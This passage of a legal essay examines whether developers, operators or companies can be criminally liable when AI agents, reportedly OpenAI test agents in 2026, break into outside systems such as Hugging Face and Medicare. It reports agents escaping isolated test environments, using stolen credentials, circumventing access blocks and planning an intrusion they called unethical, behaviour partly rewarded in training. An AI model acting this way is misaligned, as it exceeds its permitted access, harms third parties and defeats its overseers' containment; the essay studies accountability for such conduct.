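Cohen and colleagues' other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), is a civil case. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), the owner of a 2011 Porsche Panamera alleged that a satellite radio promotion had sent his car a software update that made its entertainment and communications unit restart repeatedly, draining the battery. A federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss his CFAA claim, holding that the intent element "requires merely" that the access not be a careless or inadvertent mistake.

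This standard excludes carelessness, even though it sounds low. The owner alleged that Porsche had deliberately sent the signal, or helped to send it, to the units that malfunctioned. On that account, Porsche meant to reach those computers, and only the result was unexpected. The judge was deciding only whether the owner had alleged enough to continue, and Porsche denied that it could update the units remotely at all. Seyfarth later reported a proposed settlement, which would leave the point without a verdict.

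*Van Buren* is relevant to what the defendant must know. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court held that a person who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for another. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given part of it.

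If a bad motive does not make permitted access unauthorised, then presumably a good motive does not excuse bypassing an access barrier. OpenAI could not have argued that safety research entitled its agents to use stolen credentials. The barrier makes it easy to show that the access was unauthorised, but to show that the defendant knew this, the prosecution still needs a person who was aware that the agent had reached the barrier or was about to.

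### Foreseeing an intrusion without wanting it

English law allows a jury to find that a defendant intended a result he didn't want. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. The House of Lords held that the jury could find an intention to cause serious injury only if such injury was virtually certain and the father realised this. The trial judge had set the threshold too low by referring to a "substantial risk", so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

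A single test run will rarely come close to making an intrusion virtually certain, but many runs together can. If each run has a probability *p* of ending in an intrusion, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Anthropic's 141,006 runs produced six intrusions. A developer that repeated that number of runs at the same rate would have about a 1 in 400 chance of avoiding an intrusion. If its managers knew the rate, a prosecutor could argue that they knew an intrusion was virtually certain.

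Courts would probably hesitate to accept this. A company that builds a long railway tunnel may be practically certain, from past projects, that somebody will die, yet nobody calls the death intentional. The prosecutor could reply that deaths are hard to eliminate from tunnelling, whereas the developer could have disconnected the test from the internet. That is a fair point, but it mainly shows that the developer had no good reason to take the risk, which is an argument about recklessness. In the United States, the Model Penal Code also treats awareness of a practical certainty as knowledge rather than purpose, so such awareness might not satisfy the CFAA's word "intentionally".

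### Intent without a particular target

Section 1(2) of the CMA seems more promising for a prosecutor, since the intent need not be directed at any particular program, data or computer. The CPS says this covers a hacker who has no clear idea what he will find. It would also cover someone who tells an agent to break into any company with weak security, even though the agent picks the company.

But the subsection doesn't remove section 1's requirement that "the access he intends to secure" be unauthorised. OpenAI intended its agents to access programs and data in the test environment, and it was entitled to let them into its own machines. The agents' access to Hugging Face was unauthorised, but OpenAI did not intend it.

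The London law firm Mishcon de Reya came to a similar view within days of OpenAI's disclosure. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the firm noted that the intent required by section 1 appeared to be missing, and identified a possible gap where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do real harm.

### Choosing not to know

A court may treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an incriminating fact as knowing it. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court distinguished this state of mind from recklessness and negligence. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

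*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the American law firm Alston & Bird, suggests that the doctrine of wilful blindness might apply to organisations that deploy powerful agents and deliberately avoid asking how they get their results. An operator that suspected its agent of using stolen passwords and turned off the logs would be a plausible defendant, but one that merely collected more logs than anybody read would not, because it took no deliberate step to avoid the truth. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and drew the wrong conclusion from it, which is closer to poor judgement than to wilful blindness.

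Timing also limits the doctrine of wilful blindness, which concerns facts that somebody chooses not to discover. When an operator starts an agent, no intrusion has happened yet, so the operator can only predict one. The doctrine is therefore more useful against someone who leaves an agent running for days despite strong hints that it has got into another company's systems.

### What counts as reckless

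English law once treated people as reckless if they ignored an obvious risk, even when they had never thought about it. The House of Lords abandoned that approach in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed their convictions for arson, holding that a defendant is reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him.

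The Model Penal Code's definition is similar but somewhat narrower. The defendant must consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Under either definition, an operator who never imagined that an agent might hack anyone is not reckless, even if it was foolish not to consider it.

OpenAI had more warning than that. In Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Joe Patrice compared the company's experiment to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is not a crime. He pointed out that removing safeguards was standard practice in such tests, that OpenAI had tried to contain the models, and that the exercise lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness. He wrote this before OpenAI disclosed the earlier incidents of May and early July. Those incidents make the comparison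 less reassuring, because a company whose containment had already failed twice would need to improve it before continuing.

OpenAI tightened its controls before it resumed testing. Whether the remaining risk was unreasonable would depend on what particular employees knew, how good they thought the new controls were and whether they could have run the test more safely. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to remove a safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can be a defence to an accusation of recklessness. The same document may prove that the company knew of the risk, so it helps only if the precautions were sensible.

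Even if the defendant were found reckless, the offences in the table would not cover the case, because recklessness is enough only for their damage element. Recklessness might matter more for other crimes or under a new offence.

### Does repetition remove the excuse?

After several disclosures, some lawyers argued that developers could no longer plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), thought only the first company could say it had not known what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thought another was unlikely to be anything less than "knowing". The law firm Mishcon de Reya was more cautious and expected only that the next organisation would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the consequences.

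Juries routinely infer what a defendant knew from earlier events. A manager who has read reports of three intrusions by the same model cannot plausibly say he never considered the possibility of a fourth. The way jurors apply "knowingly" could also change. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, predicted that jurors would develop a better sense of right and wrong in the use of agents, and might one day find knowledge where they would not now.

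For now, though, Peterson and Nolette thought operators would usually be negligent at worst. They imagined a struggling hospital that tells an agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts submitting inflated bills to the government. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital has done so. If the hospital's staff had read about billing agents that cheated elsewhere, they would have reason to check the invoices, but they still would not know that any were false.

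The same distinction applies to hacking. The owner of a large haulage firm knows that some of her drivers will speed this year. She does not know that a particular driver is speeding on a particular afternoon, and a court would not convict her of knowingly helping him merely because she expected some drivers to speed. In AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, said the owner of a tiger is responsible for failing to lock its cage, though he hesitated to call AI models tigers without locks. But the CFAA's access offences are written for conduct like deliberately sending the tiger into a neighbour's garden, rather than forgetting to lock the cage.

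Kajunju's argument is therefore much better at proving recklessness than knowledge. It is also stronger when the incidents are more alike. A developer learns little about its own, differently built test from news that a rival's model escaped through a misconfigured network. If the developer has watched its own model escape through a hole and restarts it without fixing anything, general knowledge begins to look like knowledge of what will happen next. A developer that honestly believes it has closed the hole does not have that knowledge, even if it is wrong.

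### The hacking test, the errand and "whatever it takes"

In a failed hacking test, the people in charge usually intend access only to the simulated targets. On the facts disclosed so far, that would defeat a charge under CFAA (a)(2)(C), (a)(5)(B) or (a)(5)(C). They also did not intend to damage an outsider's computer, which rules out (a)(5)(A), and they lacked the knowledge required by the CMA that they were causing unauthorised acts. However, if somebody discovered the intrusion while the agents were still running and decided to let them finish, that person would from then on know that the access was unauthorised and could be at least reckless about further damage. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI did this.

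The owner who sends an agent to compare room prices would be even harder to convict. She neither intended the password-guessing nor knew about it, and if she had never heard of agents behaving this way, she did not consciously take a risk either. The agent's developer, which knew nothing of her request, would be no easier to convict of these offences.

Section 3A of the CMA is better suited to a developer that sells an agent to customers it believes are likely to be criminals than to a developer of this kind. It applies to a person who supplies an "article", which can be a program, believing that it is likely to be used to commit or assist a computer-misuse offence. The CPS tells prosecutors that suspicion is not enough, and that they should consider whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes. Also, if the hotel owner lacks the mental element of the basic offence, and the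 agent is not a person, nobody has committed the offence that the developer's product is supposed to have assisted.

The sales manager who tells his agent to find a competitor's prices "whatever it takes" is much more exposed to liability. Criminal law recognises conditional intentions. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker who would have harmed drivers only if they had refused to hand over their keys had the intent to cause death or serious harm that the statute required. By analogy, a manager who wants the agent to break in if it can't get the prices otherwise intends unauthorised access, even if he hopes it won't be necessary. Under section 1(2) of the CMA, the prosecution also wouldn't have to prove that he had a particular computer in mind.

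It is hard to prove that "whatever it takes" was meant to include the intrusion. Alston & Bird suggested that, when instructions are broad or vague, courts may ask whether the intrusion was a sufficiently foreseeable consequence. Foreseeability is useful evidence, but it can't be the whole test for an offence that requires intention. In England, under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a jury need not infer that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions.

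The manager's later messages may be better evidence of his state of mind than the original instruction. If the agent reports that the price list is behind a login page and asks how to proceed, and he tells it to carry on, he will struggle to claim he had only public sources in mind. If the agent keeps a full record of its instructions, his state of mind could be easier to prove than if he had conspired with another person in conversation.

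### What prosecutors have been told to do

US Justice Department policy also requires federal prosecutors bringing a CFAA charge to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. The policy appears in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors last updated in May 2022. A warning letter, a technical barrier or the defendant's own words may help prove that awareness. The requirement is internal policy, although Johnson describes it as part of the law. It gives defendants no enforceable rights, and the department could change it without Congress's approval.

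Under the manual, prosecutors should also decline cases in which the defendant's conduct was, and was intended as, good-faith security research. That means access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm. OpenAI's experiment was security research of a kind, and the isolation was meant to prevent harm. But the agents did not enter Hugging Face to improve its security, so the exemption fits the experiment better than the intrusion. In favor of prosecution, the manual lists a new area of crime or a novel technique as a reason deterrence may be especially valuable.

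Five weeks before the July test went wrong, President Donald Trump issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". It expressly mentions using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, where somebody then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. This wording more naturally describes a person who uses an agent to hack than one whose agent hacks unexpectedly.

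Cohen and colleagues wrote that, with the order in force, companies might face legal risks that had not existed a few months before. Investigations may be more likely, but a president can't add a crime to the CFAA or remove the word "intentionally" from it.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who helped develop its policy on good-faith research, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the current CFAA to charge these intrusions. Paul Ohm, now at Georgetown University, expressed the contrary intuition at a Senate hearing in September, saying that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the Hugging Face attack would produce something like an indictment containing a confession. The substitution makes the misconduct vivid, but it also supplies the missing mental element, because an employee who had written down the thoughts in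 those accounts would have known that he was breaking in.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called such cases "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September 2026. Answering Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened his own investigation, Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models intending to commit a crime. He did not want to punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, was less specific, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law.

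When AP reported these remarks on 27 September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the intrusions. Five days later, the lawyers and officials interviewed by CyberScoop were still discussing charges as a possibility. Patel's approach would exclude every developer known to have had such an incident, since nobody has suggested that any of them built a model to commit crimes. It is also narrower than the CFAA. Under that law, an employee could still have the necessary intent if they discovered that a lawfully built agent was inside another company's servers and chose to keep it there.

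## Can a company be guilty when nobody in it meant the harm?

A prosecutor who can't find a guilty employee may still want to charge the company. Courts can convict and fine a company for most crimes, but they usually have to attribute somebody's state of mind to it first. Countries differ mainly in how senior that person must be.

### The directing mind

English courts traditionally looked for a company's guilt only among the people at the very top. In 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Cheshire advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones, and a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the shop's manager, who ran one of several hundred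 shops and should have checked the shelf, was "another person". The law treated only the directors, and the few people to whom they had delegated their full powers, as the company's mind.

Under the identification doctrine, a company's guilt depends on the personal guilt of someone senior in it. This protects large companies better than small ones, because the owner of a small business is probably more involved in its daily work. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open in 1987 and 193 people died, a manslaughter prosecution of the operating company collapsed because prosecutors couldn't show that anyone senior enough was personally guilty. Green's *The story of corporate manslaughter* traces how this and other disasters led to organisations being criminally liable for homicide. Under a 2007 Act, a jury can convict a company if the way its senior managers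 organised its activities was a gross breach of duty and caused a death, but Parliament has passed no similar law for hacking.

*Meridian* (1995), a New Zealand case that went to the Privy Council in London, made the doctrine more flexible. Two investment managers, one of them the chief investment officer, had secretly used funds under their employer's control to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. The employer had to disclose the stake once it knew about it, but its board did not know. Lord Hoffmann said a court should ask whose knowledge the legislature meant to count for the particular rule. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could escape the duty by keeping its directors uninformed. He therefore attributed the chief investment officer's knowledge to the company.

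*Meridian* lets a judge attribute a more junior person's knowledge to the company, but someone must still have known. If an AI agent had bought the stake and told no one, there would be no human knowledge to attribute. A bold judge might say that, given the purpose of a disclosure rule, a company "knows" whatever its trading software has recorded. That would be easier to accept for a duty to file a form than for a crime like hacking, where blame depends largely on what the defendant knew.

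Courts did not always use this flexibility. In 2018 English judges held that even Barclays' chief executive and finance director were not the bank's directing mind for a fundraising deal, because the board had kept the final say. The problem has troubled courts elsewhere too. In the Indian Supreme Court's judgment in *Sanofi India Ltd vs Central Bureau Of Investigation*, Justice Pardiwala (2026) discussed *Tesco*, *Meridian*, Barclays and what followed for some forty pages.

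### Senior managers

The UK Parliament has since lowered how senior a person must be for their crime to make the company liable. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company became liable for certain economic crimes, such as fraud, when a senior manager committed them. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Corporate criminal liability* that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this approach to all offences. The new rule, in section 250, applies to offences committed on or after 29 June 2026, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The manager must have been acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

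According to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, "senior manager" covers anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how they should be managed. Someone who runs a testing team at an AI developer might well qualify, whatever their job title.

If OpenAI had run its July test from an office in London, section 250 would have applied, because the agents reached the internet on 8 July, nine days after it came into force. But section 250 makes a company guilty only of an offence that a senior manager has committed. A manager who approved the test without knowing that the agents would enter anyone else's computers would not have committed the basic hacking offence under the CMA, and neither would the company. Section 250 would make a difference if a manager learned of the intrusion and let it continue, because before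 June the company could have argued that this manager was too junior for it to be held guilty of their offence.

### Employees in American law

US federal law holds companies responsible for the crimes of much more junior employees. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty if any employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), after a railway's assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. A company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed instructions. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to boycott a supplier against his superiors' orders.

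Software that breaks into a server while doing its assigned work, against its instructions, looks rather like that purchasing agent. But he was a person who could commit the crime himself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that AI remains property in law and bears no duties. The prosecution would therefore need a human employee who intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended it.

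A more radical approach combines what several employees knew. Between 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report large cash withdrawals but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew it all. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved the instruction because companies divide up knowledge among their staff and, in the court's view, shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

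Other courts have been wary of this idea. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected its use in a civil fraud case, where it risked turning several employees' innocent knowledge into a company's guilty knowledge. Some scholars read *Bank of New England* more narrowly, as a case about a bank that chose not to find out what was happening. There was also evidence in that case that individual employees knew they should file reports. The offence required the bank to act wilfully, and the jury could not establish that just by combining what different employees knew.

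OpenAI's knowledge before the attack on Hugging Face was also divided among its employees. One team had noticed agents getting onto the internet in May, other employees had looked into the alert of 27 June, and responders had found the takeover of an internal service on 5 July. Their combined knowledge is good evidence that the company knew its agents could escape. But none of them knew that agents would break into Hugging Face, so their combined knowledge doesn't include that either. Intentions are even harder to combine. One employee may want an agent to attack a test server and another may know of a hole in the network, but together they don't intend an attack on a stranger.

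### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court convict a company without finding a guilty individual. Under section 12.3, the prosecution can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. It can prove that authorisation or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, a corporate culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or the company's failure to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice across the company or in the relevant part of it.

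Courts usually look for a guilty person and then ask whether that person counts as the company. Under this approach, a court can instead infer from how the company behaves that it permitted the crime. A haulage firm might have a written rule against speeding but set delivery times that drivers can meet only by speeding. Those delivery times are better evidence of what the firm permits than the written rule is.

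The Medicare intrusion of June 2026 is a good test of the Australian rule because OpenAI's agent was doing ordinary research into public spending. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), identified unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence, but could not say whether anyone had committed it. The offence, in section 478.1, applies to data protected by an access control system.

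| What the prosecution must prove | Evidence in the Medicare case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI caused unauthorised access to restricted data | Its staff started the agent, which reached non-public files | Whether an access control system protected those files; OpenAI's conduct need only have contributed substantially to the access |
| OpenAI intended to cause the access | The agent went around the blocks it met, and OpenAI had seen agents break through restrictions in May | No employee is known to have wanted the access, so the prosecution would need to rely on culture |
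| OpenAI knew that the access was unauthorised | OpenAI found the intrusion around 11 August | No employee is known to have been aware of it in June |

A prosecutor would argue that OpenAI tolerated agents that overcame obstacles by improper means. The company had sometimes rewarded this in training, and in May at least one team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Dana McKay, an academic at RMIT University, told Information Age that calling the behaviour "misaligned" was a bit disingenuous because "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". The better-known warnings of 27 June and 5 July came after the intrusion of 18 June, so they can't show what the company had chosen to tolerate before it.

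OpenAI would reply that it rewarded this behaviour by mistake, because its grader didn't check the agents' methods, and that supervising agents poorly is different from permitting them to hack. It told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought such hacks could easily be prevented by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That is a fair criticism of the hacking tests, but this agent's job was to do research online. OpenAI could instead have restricted what the agent could send to the websites it visited.

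On the published evidence, the prosecution would have to show both that the company's culture was lax and that this culture was connected with unauthorised access.

A court may hesitate to convict a company of an intentional crime for mere carelessness, even though the Code's reference to a failure to maintain a law-abiding culture might seem to cover it. Courts have rarely had to decide this question because prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions. Hattie expected fault to be "very difficult" to prove where an agent acts in ways its operator did not direct or foresee. The case would be stronger against a company that had seen several such intrusions and kept the same practices.

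### Companies that think through their systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, goes further than the Code. In her theory of "systems intentionality", a company's systems, policies and practices show what it intends, because people set up systems to achieve things. If a bank's software charges fees to customers who have died, and the bank keeps using it after complaints, Bant's theory would not require proof that anyone at the bank meant to cheat those customers.

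The High Court of Australia considered a harmful system in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College, which taught vocational courses, relied on recruiters who sometimes signed up unsuitable students. It had protected students by phoning them after they signed up and by withdrawing those who never took part, so that they did not incur a government loan. In 2015 the college dropped both safeguards, and many people ended up with debts for courses they never really started. The court upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably. Justice James Edelman drew on Bant's work in his separate reasons.

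That is encouraging for her theory, but it doesn't establish a new rule for criminal law, because the case was civil and unconscionable conduct doesn't require proof of intention. The college's acting chief executive also knew a good deal, since the court held him liable for his part. The comparison with AI testing is still useful because OpenAI had also removed safeguards, though it did so to measure what its models could do rather than to profit from the resulting harm.

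How Bant's theory applies depends largely on what counts as the system. OpenAI's testing system included an isolated environment, which suggests that the company wanted to keep its agents away from outsiders. The agents' plan to attack Hugging Face was also a system in a sense, but the company hadn't adopted it as a practice. The theory therefore fits a company that keeps a harmful process in place better than one whose agent suddenly invents one.

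Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that a company's algorithms can be part of the company's mind when they do work that its employees' minds would otherwise do. He built on a philosophical argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook serves as Otto's memory and can be part of his mind.

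This would prevent a company from losing its guilty knowledge simply by automating a job. But Otto trusts what is written in his notebook, whereas OpenAI would have rejected its agents' plan if it had seen it. Diamantis's later proposal, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), avoids some of this difficulty by treating an algorithm more like an employee. A company would answer for an algorithm if it controlled and benefited from the algorithm's work. Under both proposals, a criminal court would still have to decide whether anything in the software amounts to intention.

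Mukherjee and Chang are more cautious. They would use a system's observable features as evidence of human fault. Its safety architecture, for instance, could help show whether the people behind it took proper care. This could help a court examine the makers' decisions even when the agent acted autonomously, but it would not make careless decisions intentional.

### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how to determine knowledge when a computer program had made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it automatically. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with hardly any offers. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set for such cases, 10 bitcoin for one ether, and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

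Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had made a mistake. At common law, this argument required B2C2 to have known of the mistake. The trades were automatic and no human at B2C2 knew about them at the time, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price to protect B2C2 if market data ran out and hadn't been trying to exploit a mistaken trader, so Quoine lost on this point. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

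The majority's approach makes sense for a program of that kind. The programmer chose the price and the conditions for using it, so the program carried out a decision he had already made. The Law Commission contrasts traditional rule-based systems, whose rules are supplied by developers, with machine-learning models, which learn their own rules from data. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to use stolen credentials if a test proved too hard.

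The court called B2C2's program deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But the reasoning in *Quoine* depends more on the programmer knowing the rule that the program later applies. An engineer can make a learned model repeat its answers exactly and still not know how it will answer a new question. A court that examined what an AI agent's developer had in mind would usually find only a general goal and perhaps some worries about safety. However, the majority was willing to consider what the programmer knew up to the time of the trades, which could matter for an agent that runs for days while its developer receives alerts.

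### Failing to prevent a crime

Some offences punish a company for failing to stop other people's crimes, and prosecutors don't have to prove that its directors knew about them. Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In 2017 Parliament created similar offences for helping people evade tax. The 2023 Act added one for fraud, which took effect in September 2025 and applies only to large organisations.

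These offences don't require senior managers to have a guilty mind, but an associated person must have had one and committed the underlying crime, even if no court has convicted them. Suppose a shop's AI agent invents a safety certificate for its advertisements. The agent isn't a person and no employee has been dishonest, so there is no fraud for the shop to have failed to prevent, however poor its procedures. If an employee had invented the certificate to increase sales, the shop, if it were a large retailer, would need to show that its procedures were reasonable.

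Article 12 of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime has the same limitation. It requires countries to make a company liable for computer crimes that its leaders commit for its benefit, and for those that poor supervision allows. In both cases, a human must have committed the offence. Countries can choose criminal, civil or administrative liability, and they may go further than the article requires.

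Australia is considering options for a failure-to-prevent offence for AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, which included considering such an offence. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, one option would apply if a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

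The proposal would change the law by letting the model's conduct trigger liability, instead of requiring a crime by an associated person. Avinash Singh, a lawyer quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), said no current Australian criminal offence governed harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. Lawmakers would still have to define "harmful conduct" without relying on the agent's state of mind. Copying a file, for instance, may be a crime or a routine backup, depending on who has permission.

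### The person in the driver's seat

When a company is hard to prosecute, prosecutors may charge the human closest to the accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. Investigators found she had been looking down at her phone. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

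The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving so that it wouldn't conflict with Uber's driving system. Months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It also did too little to check that its operators were paying attention, although people tend to stop concentrating when they supervise a machine that usually works.

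In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The different outcomes don't prove that Uber had committed a crime. Many of the decisions that made the car dangerous were Uber's, but Vasquez's failure was easier to identify and describe to a jury.

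There is a reasonable case for holding her responsible. Uber paid her to watch the road, she could have braked, and other operators need to know that the job carries real responsibility. Uber's mistakes did not force her to look at her phone. If operators could avoid blame by pointing to flaws in the system, human oversight would be a weak safeguard.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, makes the opposing argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that human operators can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system they have limited control over, protecting the company and its technology. Punishing only Vasquez gives other operators a reason to concentrate, but it gives a company much less reason to put a second person in the car. Convicting her could have been part of a fair outcome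 if somebody had also examined Uber's decisions with equal care.

AI agents may leave prosecutors with an even less suitable person to charge. The OpenAI employees closest to the danger included those who investigated the 27 June alert and advised that there was no need to stop the test. They may have made a bad judgement, but other people had designed the test, removed its safeguards and decided how closely to monitor it. A company worried about liability could give such employees the time and authority to stop a dangerous run. It could also hire somebody to approve thousands of actions a day, more than anyone could properly check, and blame that person when one turned out to be a crime.

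## Could the AI agent's own goals count as the guilty mind?

No evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in at Hugging Face. But the agents planned it, acknowledged in writing that it was unethical, and went ahead. Perhaps the prosecution could find the guilty mind in the agents instead.

That suggestion combines the claim that an AI agent can have a state the law could reasonably call intent with the claim that a court should punish the agent for it. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, as most people do with dogs. A dog may well intend to bite the postman, but no modern court would try it for assault.

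### Defining intent for a machine

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton drew on criminal law rather than psychology so that a programmer's idea of intent would have some chance of matching a court's. He assumed that intent doesn't require a human brain, and pointed out that crows in New Caledonia make hooks out of sticks to pull grubs from trees.

Under his definition of direct intent, an agent intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause the result, and aims at it. Foresight depends on the agent's own predictions, however foolish they are. The agent does not have to succeed, and the result need not be likely. For example, an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

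The requirement of an aim causes the most trouble. Ashton accepts an "implicit" aim, which exists whenever the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. This makes sense for a man who points a loaded gun at somebody's head and fires. But taken literally, it would mean that a self-driving car intends to run people over whenever it leaves the garage, because staying there would be safer. Ashton notes that a car programmed to avoid such aims might never set off. A court would do better to require evidence that the agent was actually trying to cause the result.

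He also covers results that an agent doesn't want for their own sake. A man who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because he knows they are almost certain if his plan works. Under "means-end intent", an agent also intends the steps it must take to reach its goal. The same is true in English law. In a 1960 case, a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt him.

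*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a more formal definition of intent that meets several of Ashton's criteria. It counts means as intended, but not side effects, so the bomber would not intend the deaths. In the Hugging Face case, the two definitions might therefore give different results on whether the disruption the company suffered was intended, but probably not on whether the break-in was.

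### Beliefs, desires and plans

*AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, by Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2019), starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention as a commitment to a plan. Some software stores beliefs, goals and plans separately. If someone asks such a program to spend 15 minutes finding the cheapest copy of a song, it ends up with a belief about which seller is cheapest and a plan to buy from that seller. Lagioia and Sartor argue that the program then intends to buy the song in the sense relevant to criminal law.

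Their main example is the Random Darknet Shopper, an online shopping program that artists created for an exhibition. Each week from November 2014, it had a budget of $100 in bitcoin to buy one random item from an online black market for display in a Swiss gallery. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. The authorities seized the program and its purchases, but the prosecutor dropped the case, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the exhibition raised justified possessing the drugs.

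The Shopper carried out the purchase, but it is a poor example of machine intent because it picked items at random and had no particular aim of buying ecstasy. The artists are easier to blame, because they sent it to a market where it was highly likely to buy something illegal. Lagioia and Sartor therefore consider a more sophisticated shopper that forms its own plan to buy drugs, without its owners intending this or taking an unreasonable risk. In that version, only the program has the mental element, and no one is criminally liable.

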